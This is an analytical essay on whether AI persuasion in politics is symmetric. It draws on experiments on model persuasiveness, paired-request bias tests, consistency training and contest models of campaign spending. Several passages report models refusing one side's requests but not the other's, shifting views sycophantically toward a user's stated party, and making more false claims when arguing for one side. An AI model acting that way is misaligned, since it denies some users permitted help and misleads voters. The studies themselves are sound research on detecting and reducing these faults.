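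Swapping the political sides of a case is a fair test of bias only if every other fact that matters to the verdict stays the same. Otherwise, the verdicts can differ without being partisan. If one council took its forecast from a study and another made its forecast up, only the second lied. If a lobby sends a leaflet under its own name, readers know they are getting one side, which they may not know if the lobby hides its name.

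Comparing two sides while keeping everything else the same is hard. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a test that gives models paired versions of international conflicts. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise of just one version in 22.3 per cent of pairs. The researchers tentatively suggest that models find some versions less plausible, which is different from preferring one country. Similarly, someone who can't imagine their own party inventing a forecast may be rejecting the story as implausible instead of judging the act.

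The test detects double standards, but it doesn't determine which tactics are fair, so a person who thinks every trick is fair in politics will pass it. It also concerns whether an act was wrong, not how much damage it did, and equally wrong acts can be unequally dangerous. Both campaigns used the same kind of deception, but the town lost 370 points when shopkeepers were misled about the beneficial charge and 160 when they were misled about the harmful one.

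### Persuading people in both directions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, provides the strongest sign of unequal persuasiveness. It covers two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In August 2025 the models argued only one side of two American issues, supporting lower in-state tuition at state colleges for immigrants who are in the country illegally and opposing an increase in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

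In November 2025 Chen, Kalla and Le tested both sides of both issues with Grok 4, which they had already used in August, and three newer models. They asked participants for their views and then had a model argue the opposite. They counted support for either policy as the liberal position and opposition as the conservative one.

All four models were more persuasive in the liberal direction. Averaged over the two issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 26.2 percentage points when it argued the liberal position and 11.8 points when it argued the conservative one, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. The figures for GPT-5 were 20.9 and 11.9, for Gemini 3 20.7 and 9.5, and for Grok 4 16.9 and 7.9. These averages hide a large difference between the issues:

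| Model | Immigration, liberal direction | Immigration, conservative direction | Minimum wage, liberal direction | Minimum wage, conservative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

On immigration, the models were roughly two and a half to five times as persuasive in the liberal direction as in the conservative one. On the minimum wage, the gaps between the two directions were 2 to 4 points, well within the margin of error.

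The percentages come from reducing participants' answers on a five-point scale to two categories. The minimum-wage gap reverses on the full scale, where arguments against the higher wage moved people by 0.56 to 0.70 points and arguments for it by 0.32 to 0.52. This may be because many supporters started out strongly in favour, so they could move a point, from "strongly agree" to "agree", without changing sides.

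Neither measure can show that the models argue better for liberal policies, because only opponents of a policy heard the case for it and only supporters heard the case against it. Suppose a model argues equally well for and against the road charge, but supporters of the charge hold their view more firmly than opponents do. The model might then move opponents by 10 points and supporters by 5. In this kind of experiment, the model would look twice as persuasive when arguing for the charge, although the whole difference came from the audience.

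Chen, Kalla and Le make the same point and leave four explanations open. The models may argue better for Democratic positions, conservative participants may be easier to persuade, the recruitment website may attract an unusual group of people, or the two issues may be unrepresentative.

Their August experiment gives a hint that the models are not the whole cause of the gap. A human campaign video moved opinion 13.5 points in favour of the tuition policy, compared with 20.3 points for the models. Another video moved opinion about 5.9 points against the minimum wage, an estimate the researchers adapted from an earlier experiment, compared with 13.6 points for the models. The videos therefore showed a gap in the same direction, and the models' lead over them was about as large for the conservative position (7.7 points) as for the liberal one (6.8 points). This is only a hint because each direction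 involved a different issue.

### A design that could settle it

A better experiment would randomly give people the case for the road charge or the case against it, with even odds whatever they believed beforehand. Researchers would then compare people who started from the same point on the scale.

Starting points matter because someone who begins at 95 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models outperformed expert human persuaders by 8.7 points among people with relatively low initial agreement and by 3.7 points among people with relatively high agreement. They suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. The cleanest comparison would use people near the middle, who can move about equally far in either direction.

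The experiment would also need many issues, as in the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tests whether disclosing a chatbot's aims weakens its persuasion, offers a more compact design. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 60 British policy stances, four from each of 15 policy areas, with at least one Labour-leaning and one Conservative-leaning stance in every area. They favoured stances that had proved persuasive before. A test of symmetry should not do this, because it could remove more weak arguments from one side than from the other.

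Studies should also have skilled people argue both sides of the same issues. If people showed the same gap between sides as the models, the gap would come from the issues or the audience.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) came closer to this design in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, and have since updated the experiment with 2026 models. Each of their 1,523 American participants considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly chose which side the model argued, regardless of the participant's views. Some participants talked to a model that was not told to argue a side, and others had no conversation. After three minutes, participants said whether they supported the proposal.

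Models instructed to argue a side were persuasive in both directions. Conservative arguments multiplied the odds of choosing the conservative side by 2.16, and liberal arguments multiplied the odds of choosing the liberal side by about 1.54. The larger effect was on the conservative side, the reverse of the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le. However, the margins of error overlap (1.74 to 2.67 for conservative arguments and 1.22 to 1.92 for liberal ones), so the conservative advantage is not clear. The two directions also used different models, because the researchers picked those that leaned furthest each way on each topic.

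Campaigns on both sides can therefore expect a substantial effect from a model that argues for them. The experiments differ on which side gains more, and the results for immigration and the minimum wage suggest that it depends on the issue.

### A model's own leaning

Chatbots tend to express liberal opinions. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to answer a national political survey as if they were voters, every model they placed on the scale came out on the Democratic side. Many people therefore expect a liberal advantage in persuasion, but models had no detectable effect on participants in either direction when they discussed a topic without instructions to argue a side.

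*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports a different result for spoken conversations about feminism. People moved towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough even when the model was not instructed to persuade them. Models instructed to persuade could move people towards either stance, but not equally well. The researchers suggest that a model argues more coherently for positions its training favours, which would be a real limit on its capability. They add that the imbalance could favour different views on other subjects. A single topic cannot show whether the imbalance comes from the model or from what people already think about feminism.

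A model's persuasiveness also depends on what voters think of it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned some participants that a model was biased against their party before it tried to correct their misconceptions. The stronger of two warnings made the model 28 per cent less persuasive. If politicians on one side tell their voters more often that chatbots are biased, the same argument will persuade those voters less.

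### False claims for one side

Models can persuade equally well for two candidates and still make more false claims when arguing for one of them. Hause Lin and colleagues studied this in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The models argued for particular candidates, and participants knew the models would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

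Lin's team checked thousands of the models' statements and found most accurate. But Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than claims for left-leaning ones. This gap appeared across countries and models, even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute it to "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

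That explanation covers at least two possibilities. The models' training text may contain more false claims in support of right-leaning candidates, which the models then repeat. Or it may contain fewer accurate arguments for them, so that a model runs out of facts sooner and starts making claims up. Two other explanations don't involve the models' knowledge. The right-leaning candidates in these elections may have been harder to defend accurately, or the fact-checking may have been stricter on one side.

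Further tests could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give the model verified facts about each candidate. If the gap closed, the cause would be missing knowledge, which a campaign could easily supply. Researchers could also have fact-checkers with different politics rate the same claims. If the gap depended on who rated them, part of it would come from the measurement.

Voters who talk to a model arguing for a right-leaning candidate will hear more falsehoods than those who talk to one arguing for a left-leaning candidate. This gap does not give right-leaning campaigns a persuasive advantage. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain stressed that neither Lin's team nor Hackenburg's claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive. The voters who hear these falsehoods may be on the left or the right, so voters on either side may come to believe them.

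A rule that treats both sides the same can therefore affect one side more. If these findings hold in real campaigns, a ban on false claims by campaign chatbots would penalize right-leaning campaigns more often. The ban would still pass the party-swapping test as long as the same false claim carried the same penalty for either side.

### Paired requests and what they measure

On ordinary policy questions, models seem willing to argue either side. In the November experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a model refused to persuade in only one conversation, in which Claude discussed both sides instead. Models respond less evenly to requests to praise or attack politically charged people, groups and ideas.

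Long Phan, Devin Kim and colleagues examined such requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They chose 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They then used five wordings to ask models to explain or argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, which gave 1,000 pairs of requests. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a strong critique of Christianity but declined to write a matching attack on Islam, offering to criticise specific doctrines and movements instead.

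Phan and colleagues scored the answers for sentiment consistency and helpfulness consistency. For the first, a judge model compares the two answers in a pair and looks for differences in framing, such as caveats that appear on only one side. For the second, it rates each answer separately on how fully it does what the user asked. The table also gives even-handedness scores from a test published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. That test checks whether a model gives comparable help with opposing requests.

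| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | not given |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports the company's own even-handedness scores: 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It explains that a model would score poorly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other.

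Claude Opus 4.7 can score at least 90 per cent on even-handedness and 39.3 per cent on sentiment consistency because the tests measure different things. Suppose it writes leaflets of equal length for and against the road charge. The leaflet in favour says that "experts expect" quicker deliveries, while the leaflet against says that "some shopkeepers fear" a loss of customers. Both campaigners get the help they asked for, but the wording makes the case for the charge sound better founded.

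Helpfulness consistency is an average of helpfulness, so a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would score 50 per cent, as would a model that half-helps both. Sentiment consistency should distinguish these two models, but the percentage doesn't show which side benefits. *Clash of Languages* (2026) subtracts the refusal and hedging scores for one side of a question from those for the other, so the sign of the result shows which side got less help.

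A model's overall refusal rate is also a poor guide to whether it refuses evenly. In *Poli-Bias*, GPT-OSS-120B refused outright in 21.1 per cent of its responses and Qwen3.5-122B in 22.2 per cent. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one version of a conflict in 3.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 18.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B.

A model's political bias score can depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models expressed more conservative views when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but shifted much less in the progressive direction for a progressive user. A test that does not mention the user's politics therefore measures only the model's default behaviour, and a campaigner who states a party may get different responses.

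### Equal refusal and equal advocacy

Suppose one campaigner asks for a one-sided leaflet in favour of the road charge and another asks for one against it. A model treats them equally if it writes both leaflets, refuses both, or gives each campaigner the same balanced summary, which neither wanted.

Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to refusing both sides equally. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, its sentiment consistency was 48.6 per cent, the highest in the table, but its helpfulness consistency was 24.4 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast came closer to arguing equally for both sides. When the request began with "Argue that", it scored 99.5 per cent for helpfulness and 71.0 per cent for sentiment consistency.

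If the model refuses both campaigns, they can't use it to mislead shopkeepers, but they also can't use it to explain an honest forecast. If it writes for both, each campaign can use it for either purpose. A model that wrote deceptive leaflets for everyone who asked would be even-handed, so a high fairness score is not evidence that a model is safe.

So developers need a separate test for deception. Anthropic forbids using Claude for deceptive political campaigns, whatever their politics. It also tests its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A request counts as harmful because of what the user wants to do, not which side the user supports. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600.

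### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to remove the asymmetries with further training on about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half the training prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was. The model earned a higher reward for answering fully than for hedging or refusing.

The other half simply asked about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed the model's answer on a scale between them, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. The training program then multiplied this reward by another for helpfulness:

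| Answer | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The multiplication keeps the model from earning a high reward by avoiding the question. A helpful but slightly slanted answer earns more than a balanced one that says very little.

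Phan and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, and even-handedness from 82 to 98 per cent. All four judge models gave it the highest average consistency of the models compared. Instructions alone helped much less. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on political balance that Anthropic uses on its website, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent.

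Unequal willingness therefore seems to come from training and to be reducible with more training. Similarly, Aldahoul and colleagues found that the opinions three models expressed were mostly near the political centre before their developers trained them to follow instructions, and close to those of strong Democrats afterwards. If training can both create and reduce a leaning, a developer could also use training to favour either side deliberately.

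The method left the model's sentiment consistency far from perfect, even after training. Its definition of balance also depends on the two reference answers. If the right-wing answer on some topic were milder than the left-wing one, the midpoint between them would lean left, and the model would learn that slant. Phan and colleagues built the test around American and Western politics. They also tested only single replies, so they could not detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

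### Which side uses the tools

Of the ways the danger could be symmetric, equal use by both political sides has the least evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but they don't say how this use divides by party. A count from one election would not settle whether use is equal, because a party that loses to a campaign with better chatbots has a strong reason to get its own.

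If one side used models more, it would cause more of the current harm, and investigators would be right to give it more attention. The same deception would be just as wrong when the other side used it. The other side might still have the means, since users choose which stance a general-purpose model argues for. Unequal access to the best models would be a more serious imbalance, because a campaign cannot correct it by changing an instruction.

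### When one policy really is better

A critic might still object to treating the two sides alike. If one version of the road charge would benefit the town and another would harm it, the campaigns for them do not deserve equal success. Even-handedness can also mislead people. Phan and colleagues list false balance, or giving equal weight to unequal arguments, as a manipulative technique, and they warn that the midpoint between left and right on an issue is not necessarily the consensus.

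The objection is right that the policies can differ in value, but deception can still be equally wrong on both sides. A rule against bribing jurors applies to both sides in a trial without implying that every defendant is equally likely to be guilty. In the same way, a rule against deceiving shopkeepers can bind both campaigns even if one of them is right about the charge.

A model can treat campaigns equally without treating their claims as equally well supported. It can help both sides write leaflets and still point out that one side's traffic forecast is wrong. If the evidence on traffic all points one way, an even-handed model should report that to whoever asks. Inventing a dispute about the forecast would be false balance, but helping an opponent argue that the charge is unfair to cleaners would not.

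The reply is weakest when the better policy, such as the beneficial charge, would fail unless its supporters exaggerated. A standard based on outcomes would excuse the exaggeration, but the town can't write a rule that permits lies only from campaigners who are right.

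## What follows when rival campaigns have the same tool

When rival campaigns use the same language model, their persuasion can change who wins the vote, or leave many people misinformed, even if average opinion stays where it started. A rule that binds both campaigns may seem unnecessary because a misleading leaflet for the road charge and an equally skilful one against it might cancel out. That argument is partly right about average opinion, but it overlooks the other two effects.

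### What cancels and what does not

Suppose one contact from either campaign, such as a leaflet or a chat, moves a voter 5 points towards that campaign's side. If the campaign for the charge reaches 60 per cent of voters and the campaign against it reaches 40 per cent, average opinion shifts by:

(0.6 × 5) − (0.4 × 5) = 1 point

If both reach the same share of voters, the net shift is zero, although both have paid for every contact.

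A net shift of zero in opinion can still change the result, because each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. Suppose the supporters' leaflets move ten shopkeepers from 47 to 52 on the 100-point scale, while the opponents' leaflets move ten residents from 90 to 85. The average across these 20 people stays the same, but the charge gains ten votes. For the votes to cancel, the campaigns also have to reach voters who are equally close to changing sides.

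Rival campaigns can cancel out each other's effect on the vote and still leave people deceived. Without a campaign, the harmful version of the charge loses by 60 votes to 40, but it passes by 51 to 49 if its supporters mislead 11 shopkeepers. If the opponents then use the same language model to convince 11 residents, falsely, that the charge will double the price of their parking permits, it fails by 60 to 40 again, and the town avoids losing 160 points. But 22 people have voted against their own interests because the campaigns misled them, and they may carry these false beliefs into the next vote.

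### Why cheaper persuasion need not save money

A simple model from economics suggests that a cheaper way of writing leaflets would not let both campaigns spend less, even if they mostly offset each other. The model starts from a contest success function, which *An Introduction to Contests* defines as a rule that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. In the best-known version, the Tullock contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

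Let x be one campaign's effort and y its rival's. Each unit of effort costs c, and winning is worth V to either side. The first campaign expects to gain:

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

It should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what that unit costs:

V × y / (x + y)² = c

The two campaigns are identical, so they choose the same effort. Putting y = x into the equation gives V / 4x = c, and therefore:

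effort = V / 4c

spending = c × V / 4c = V / 4

In this model, the amount each campaign spends doesn't depend on the cost per message. If winning is worth £40,000 to each campaign and a message costs £1, each sends 10,000 messages and spends £10,000. If a language model cuts the cost to 10p, each sends 100,000 messages and still spends £10,000, and each campaign's chance of winning is still one half.

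Both campaigns would be better off if they could agree to send one message each, since they would have the same even odds and spend almost nothing. The agreement would be hard to keep, because a campaign that secretly sent nine more messages would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 91 per cent.

The extra messages also take up voters' time, which neither campaign includes in its accounts. If someone spends 30 seconds reading each message, the town's total reading time rises from about 170 hours to about 1,700.

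### What the spending result depends on

The figure of V/4 holds only if the campaigns value winning equally, pay the same amount per unit of effort, and judge their own chances correctly. In addition, neither campaign can run out of money or of voters willing to read, and effort must count in exact proportion to its quantity.

The assumption that voters will read any number of messages is the most likely to fail. If they ignore everything after the first 20,000 from each side, campaigns paying 10p a message will stop there and spend £2,000 each, so cheaper messages would save them money. Additional messages may also lose their effect gradually. If a campaign has to send four times as many messages to double their weight, each side spends V/8 instead of V/4, but the amount still doesn't depend on c.

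Overconfidence can also reduce spending. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines contestants who all overestimate the effect of their own effort. When there are only two, overconfidence makes both try less hard, because each already expects to win and sees little to gain from another message. If both road-charge campaigns believed their messages were twice as effective as they are, each would spend about £8,900 instead of £10,000.

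*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) derives the share rule from an audience that updates its beliefs on the evidence each side produces. The audience's decision depends on the truth and other objective facts, the audience's biases, and the resources each side spends. Under different conditions, the paper derives a rule based on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Under that rule, spending can rise or fall as persuasion gets cheaper.

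If the facts favour one campaign, the contest gives a mildly reassuring result. When each of that campaign's messages counts as much as three from its rival, it wins 75 per cent of the time, whatever messages cost, provided both campaigns pay the same. So if a language model makes persuasion equally cheap for both, the better-supported side keeps its full advantage. But evidence may cost more to find than to invent. If the dishonest campaign pays half as much per message as the honest one, the honest campaign's chance of winning falls to 60 per cent.

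### Moving opinion out of a rival's reach

The contest ends with one vote, but governments and their opponents compete repeatedly. When a government persuades people today, it also changes the opinions that its rival will later have to work with. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this repeated competition. The persuaders in the model are "elites", meaning whoever governs and can pay to change public opinion. For the road charge, the elite could be the party that runs the council.

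Each period of the model has four steps:

1. The elite learns which policy it wants this time. Circumstances decide this at random, so it cannot be sure what it will want next time.
2. It may pay to change the share of people who support the policy. The cost is convex, which means that moving opinion twice as far costs more than twice as much.
3. The majority's choice becomes policy. If opinion is evenly split, the elite chooses.
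4. The elite receives a fixed benefit if the policy is the one it wanted.

Suppose winning once is worth 9 units, and the cost of moving opinion, in the same units, is the square of the percentage points moved, divided by 100. Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 1 unit, 20 costs 4, and 30 costs 9. Nobody would move opinion by more than 30 percentage points just to win once, because the cost would exceed the benefit.

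Suppose a council wants the road charge this year, when 70 per cent of the town supports it, but has an even chance of wanting to drop it next year. If the council does nothing now and later wants to drop the charge, bringing support down to 50 per cent will cost 4, so its expected cost is 2. If it instead reduces support to about 63 per cent this year, and to 50 per cent next year only if necessary, its expected cost falls to about 1.3. The council therefore weakens support for a policy it currently wants.

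Kunievsky proves that a single elite, whether it plans for two periods or indefinitely, either leaves opinion where it is or moves it closer to an even split. Once opinion is evenly split, the elite keeps it there. When persuasion costs less, the elite can afford larger steps, so opinion moves toward the middle faster.

In the second half of the model, two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public becomes a risk for whoever governs, because the rival can win it over at no cost. A large majority is safer, since the rival may find it too expensive to overturn. Kunievsky calls the safe positions nearest an even split "semi-locks". In the example, they are at 80 and 20 per cent.

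The table shows what party A can expect if it governs this year, starting from 70 per cent support, and party B governs next year. Again there is an even chance that A will want the charge next year.

| Support that A leaves behind | Cost to A | A's expected total if it wants the charge this year | A's expected total if it opposes the charge this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no change) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
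| 50% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 25 | −20.5 | −11.5 |

If A wants the charge, it should raise support to 80 per cent. B would then have to pay 9 to gain 9, which isn't worth it, so the charge survives. If A opposes the charge, it should bring support down to 50 per cent and take its one win. Competition can therefore make the town either more united or more divided from the same starting point.

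Cheaper persuasion can also either lead A to build a larger majority or remove its reason to build one. If moving opinion costs half as much, A's safe position moves from 80 to about 92 per cent, and A still gains by going there. If it costs a quarter as much, B can afford to move opinion by 60 points, so even unanimous support would not be safe and A has no reason to build it. Similarly, in Kunievsky's long-run simulations, rivals may preserve a broad consensus to deter each other when persuasion is expensive, but opinion settles at an even split once persuasion is cheap enough that neither can deter the other.

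These results come from theory and simulation, without data on real governments. "Polarisation" here means only how close the public is to an even split. A town can be divided 50 to 50 over a road charge without anybody disliking their neighbours. Kunievsky leaves out the harm that division may do, such as political violence or lost cohesion, so the model cannot show how much worse off a divided town would be. The model also assumes that opinion stays where an elite leaves it. If persuasion wears off between one government and the next, semi-locks are less secure than the model implies.

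### How competing persuaders can reveal more

Equal access looks better when rivals compete over evidence. In the courtroom example from *Bayesian Persuasion*, the prosecutor chose an investigation that made 30 innocent defendants look as suspicious as 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicted all 60. If the defence lawyer can also order investigations, the defence will order a test that clears some of the 60. If that leaves the judge inclined to acquit people who may be guilty, the prosecutor will order another test. As long as the judge is unsure, whichever side is losing has a reason to produce more evidence. They stop only when the judge knows who is guilty, and so convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

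*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to increase the information revealed when every persuader can choose any kind of evidence, including evidence tied to what a rival's investigation finds. Without that freedom, the effect of competition is ambiguous. *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), by the same economists, identifies the exact condition under which rivals never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each persuader must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on their own.

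A language model alone does not meet this condition. It may help opponents of the charge write as well as the council, but it can't give them the council's traffic counts. In the three-neighbourhood case, a rival with only a good writing tool could point out that the politician's study was incomplete but could not supply what was missing.

A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, offers some support for the hopeful view. It compared a single persuader with two rivals who revealed information publicly, one after the other. The single persuader used deliberately imprecise evidence, as the theory predicts. The two rivals revealed more in total, and the first relied less on imprecise evidence.

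Political scientists have found a related effect with framing, the practice of emphasising one consideration over others, such as fairness to cleaners over air quality. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. People who saw opposing frames of similar strength tended to return to positions that matched their own values. But competition did not eliminate the influence of framing, only changed it, and a strong frame could beat a weak one.

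They also found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. This finding is a reason to doubt the simple contest model, in which sending more messages always raises the chance of winning. It also makes equal access to a good language model more valuable to the side with less money, since a well-chosen argument may not need much repetition.

Voters can provide some of the competition themselves by discussing issues with each other. *Framing and Deliberation* reports an experiment in which participants could talk about an issue after reading about it. Under certain conditions, these conversations removed the influence of the original framing. This depended on the mix of people, because a group that has read only one frame has nobody to supply the other.

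### When each voter hears only one side

All these hopeful results require the same person to hear both sides, which two campaigns of equal size do not guarantee. The judge sees evidence from both the prosecution and the defence, and the participants who returned to their own values had read both frames.

If each campaign reaches 60 per cent of the town at random, 36 per cent of voters hear from both, 48 per cent hear from only one, and 16 per cent hear from neither. If the campaigns instead choose audiences that overlap as little as possible, 20 per cent hear from both and 80 per cent hear from only one. The net shift in average opinion is zero in both cases, so a poll of the whole town would not reveal the difference.

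Competition tends to reduce this separation because both campaigns want to win over the voters most likely to change sides. If the shopkeepers will decide the result, they will probably hear from both campaigns. Committed voters are more likely to hear from only one side, but they are also less likely to change their vote.

Still, a campaign can reach the same voter as its rival without answering the rival's claims. An opponent who sees a public leaflet promising quicker deliveries can reply with the forecast of lost customers. If the promise comes in a private message or a chatbot conversation, the opponent may never learn of it. A language model can predict the obvious arguments, as ARGUS does, and answer them in advance, but it cannot predict an invented forecast or a promise made only to shopkeepers.

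Tailoring prevents rival campaigns from countering each other when it sends their messages to different people or hides one side's messages from those who could rebut them. This is true even if tailored messages are no more persuasive than general ones. A campaign that published all its messages would let its rival reply, but would lose the advantage of making incompatible promises to different audiences.

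### Who gains if access is unequal

The discussion so far assumes that rival campaigns have equal access to the same tool. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments compared AI with expert human persuaders, warn that the most capable systems may go to those who already have the most resources, such as large companies, well-funded campaigns and states. They could use these systems to supplement or replace the professional persuaders they now employ for text-based campaigns, which would widen existing imbalances in who can sway the public.

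In the contest model, a campaign that pays a quarter as much as its rival per unit of effective persuasion wins 80 per cent of the time. With a prize of £40,000, each campaign spends £6,400. An observer who compared only their spending would think the contest was even, although one campaign was buying four times as much persuasion as the other.

Having more at stake produces the same imbalance. If a lobby values winning four times as much as a residents' group does, it spends four times as much and also wins 80 per cent of the time. Cutting the cost of persuasion by the same proportion for both sides does not change those odds. The residents' chances improve only if their costs fall proportionally more than the lobby's.

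Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with established rivals. A national lobby already employs skilled writers, while a residents' group may have none. Suppose delivering a message costs each side 10p, but writing it costs the lobby another 10p and the residents another 70p. Each message then costs the residents four times as much. If a language model makes writing almost free for everyone, both sides pay about 10p and the residents' cost disadvantage disappears.

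The benefit would be much smaller if the residents' main problem were reaching voters, because a language model cannot supply an advertising budget or a list of phone numbers. Small campaigners gain most when their main obstacle is a lack of writing skill, as it may be when they reply to a public consultation or prepare a speech for a council meeting.

Open models also favour the counter-case, since the *Levers* study showed that even one small enough for a laptop can be as persuasive as a leading commercial model. A residents' group could not collect the conversations needed to train such a system, but it could use one that someone else had released. If access to the best systems stayed expensive, the lobby would regain the advantage.

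### The power of the companies that supply the models

Even if rival campaigns had equal access to language models, the companies that build the models would still hold power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If every campaign in the country depended on one company's model, some might be refused the help they wanted even though all paid the same price.

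Bias could be much subtler than a refusal. Suppose the language model writes for both road-charge campaigns but adds more caveats to the case against the charge, making those leaflets only two-thirds as effective. In the contest model, the opponents' chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 per cent. They would probably not notice, because they see only the leaflets the language model writes for them. To detect the bias, somebody would have to send it matching requests for both sides and compare the results, as Phan and colleagues did.

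The evidence so far shows that suppliers could do this, but not that they do it on purpose. Models treat some matching requests unevenly, but training can cause this without anyone intending it. A supplier would have a clearer motive if it had a stake in the vote, for example if the town were deciding whether to let the company build a data centre.

Competition between suppliers limits this power. A campaign that distrusts one company's model can try another's, or use an open model that no company can change after release. The limit is weaker if several suppliers share the same leaning. It is also weaker if voters go straight to a chatbot for advice, because campaigns don't choose which model voters use.

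More persuasion may also leave citizens better informed, since language models persuade largely by supplying facts. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this depends on what AI replaces and how accurate it is. A conversation with mostly accurate claims could inform a shopkeeper better than a slogan would, even if the persuader is partisan, but the shopkeeper may end up knowing less if it replaces a careful newspaper report. Even accurate claims may not help if they arrive faster than the shopkeeper can judge which ones matter.

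## How much of the effect measured in experiments reaches voters

Language models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders mostly because they are faster. In the experiments that measured this lead, researchers paid people to take part in the conversation. A campaign has to get voters' attention first, and most voters ignore it. The effect on a real vote is therefore likely to be much smaller than in an experiment, although researchers disagree about how much smaller.

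### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policies and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

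The researchers gave the human side a lot of help. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The models still beat every group:

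| Human persuaders | Their attitude shift | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They could practise against the model, reread their old conversations and see what the model would have written at any point. Their attitude shift rose by 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

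Holding the models to human speed and length did more to reduce their lead over the coached debaters, which fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Without those limits, the models had averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under those limits, the models argued about as well as the coached champions, and their lead came from how much more they could write.

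Much of the extra text consisted of checkable claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in attitude shift, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. This correlation doesn't prove that making more claims persuades people, because the slowed models also wrote shorter messages and kept people waiting, but it fits the pattern in the *Levers* study.

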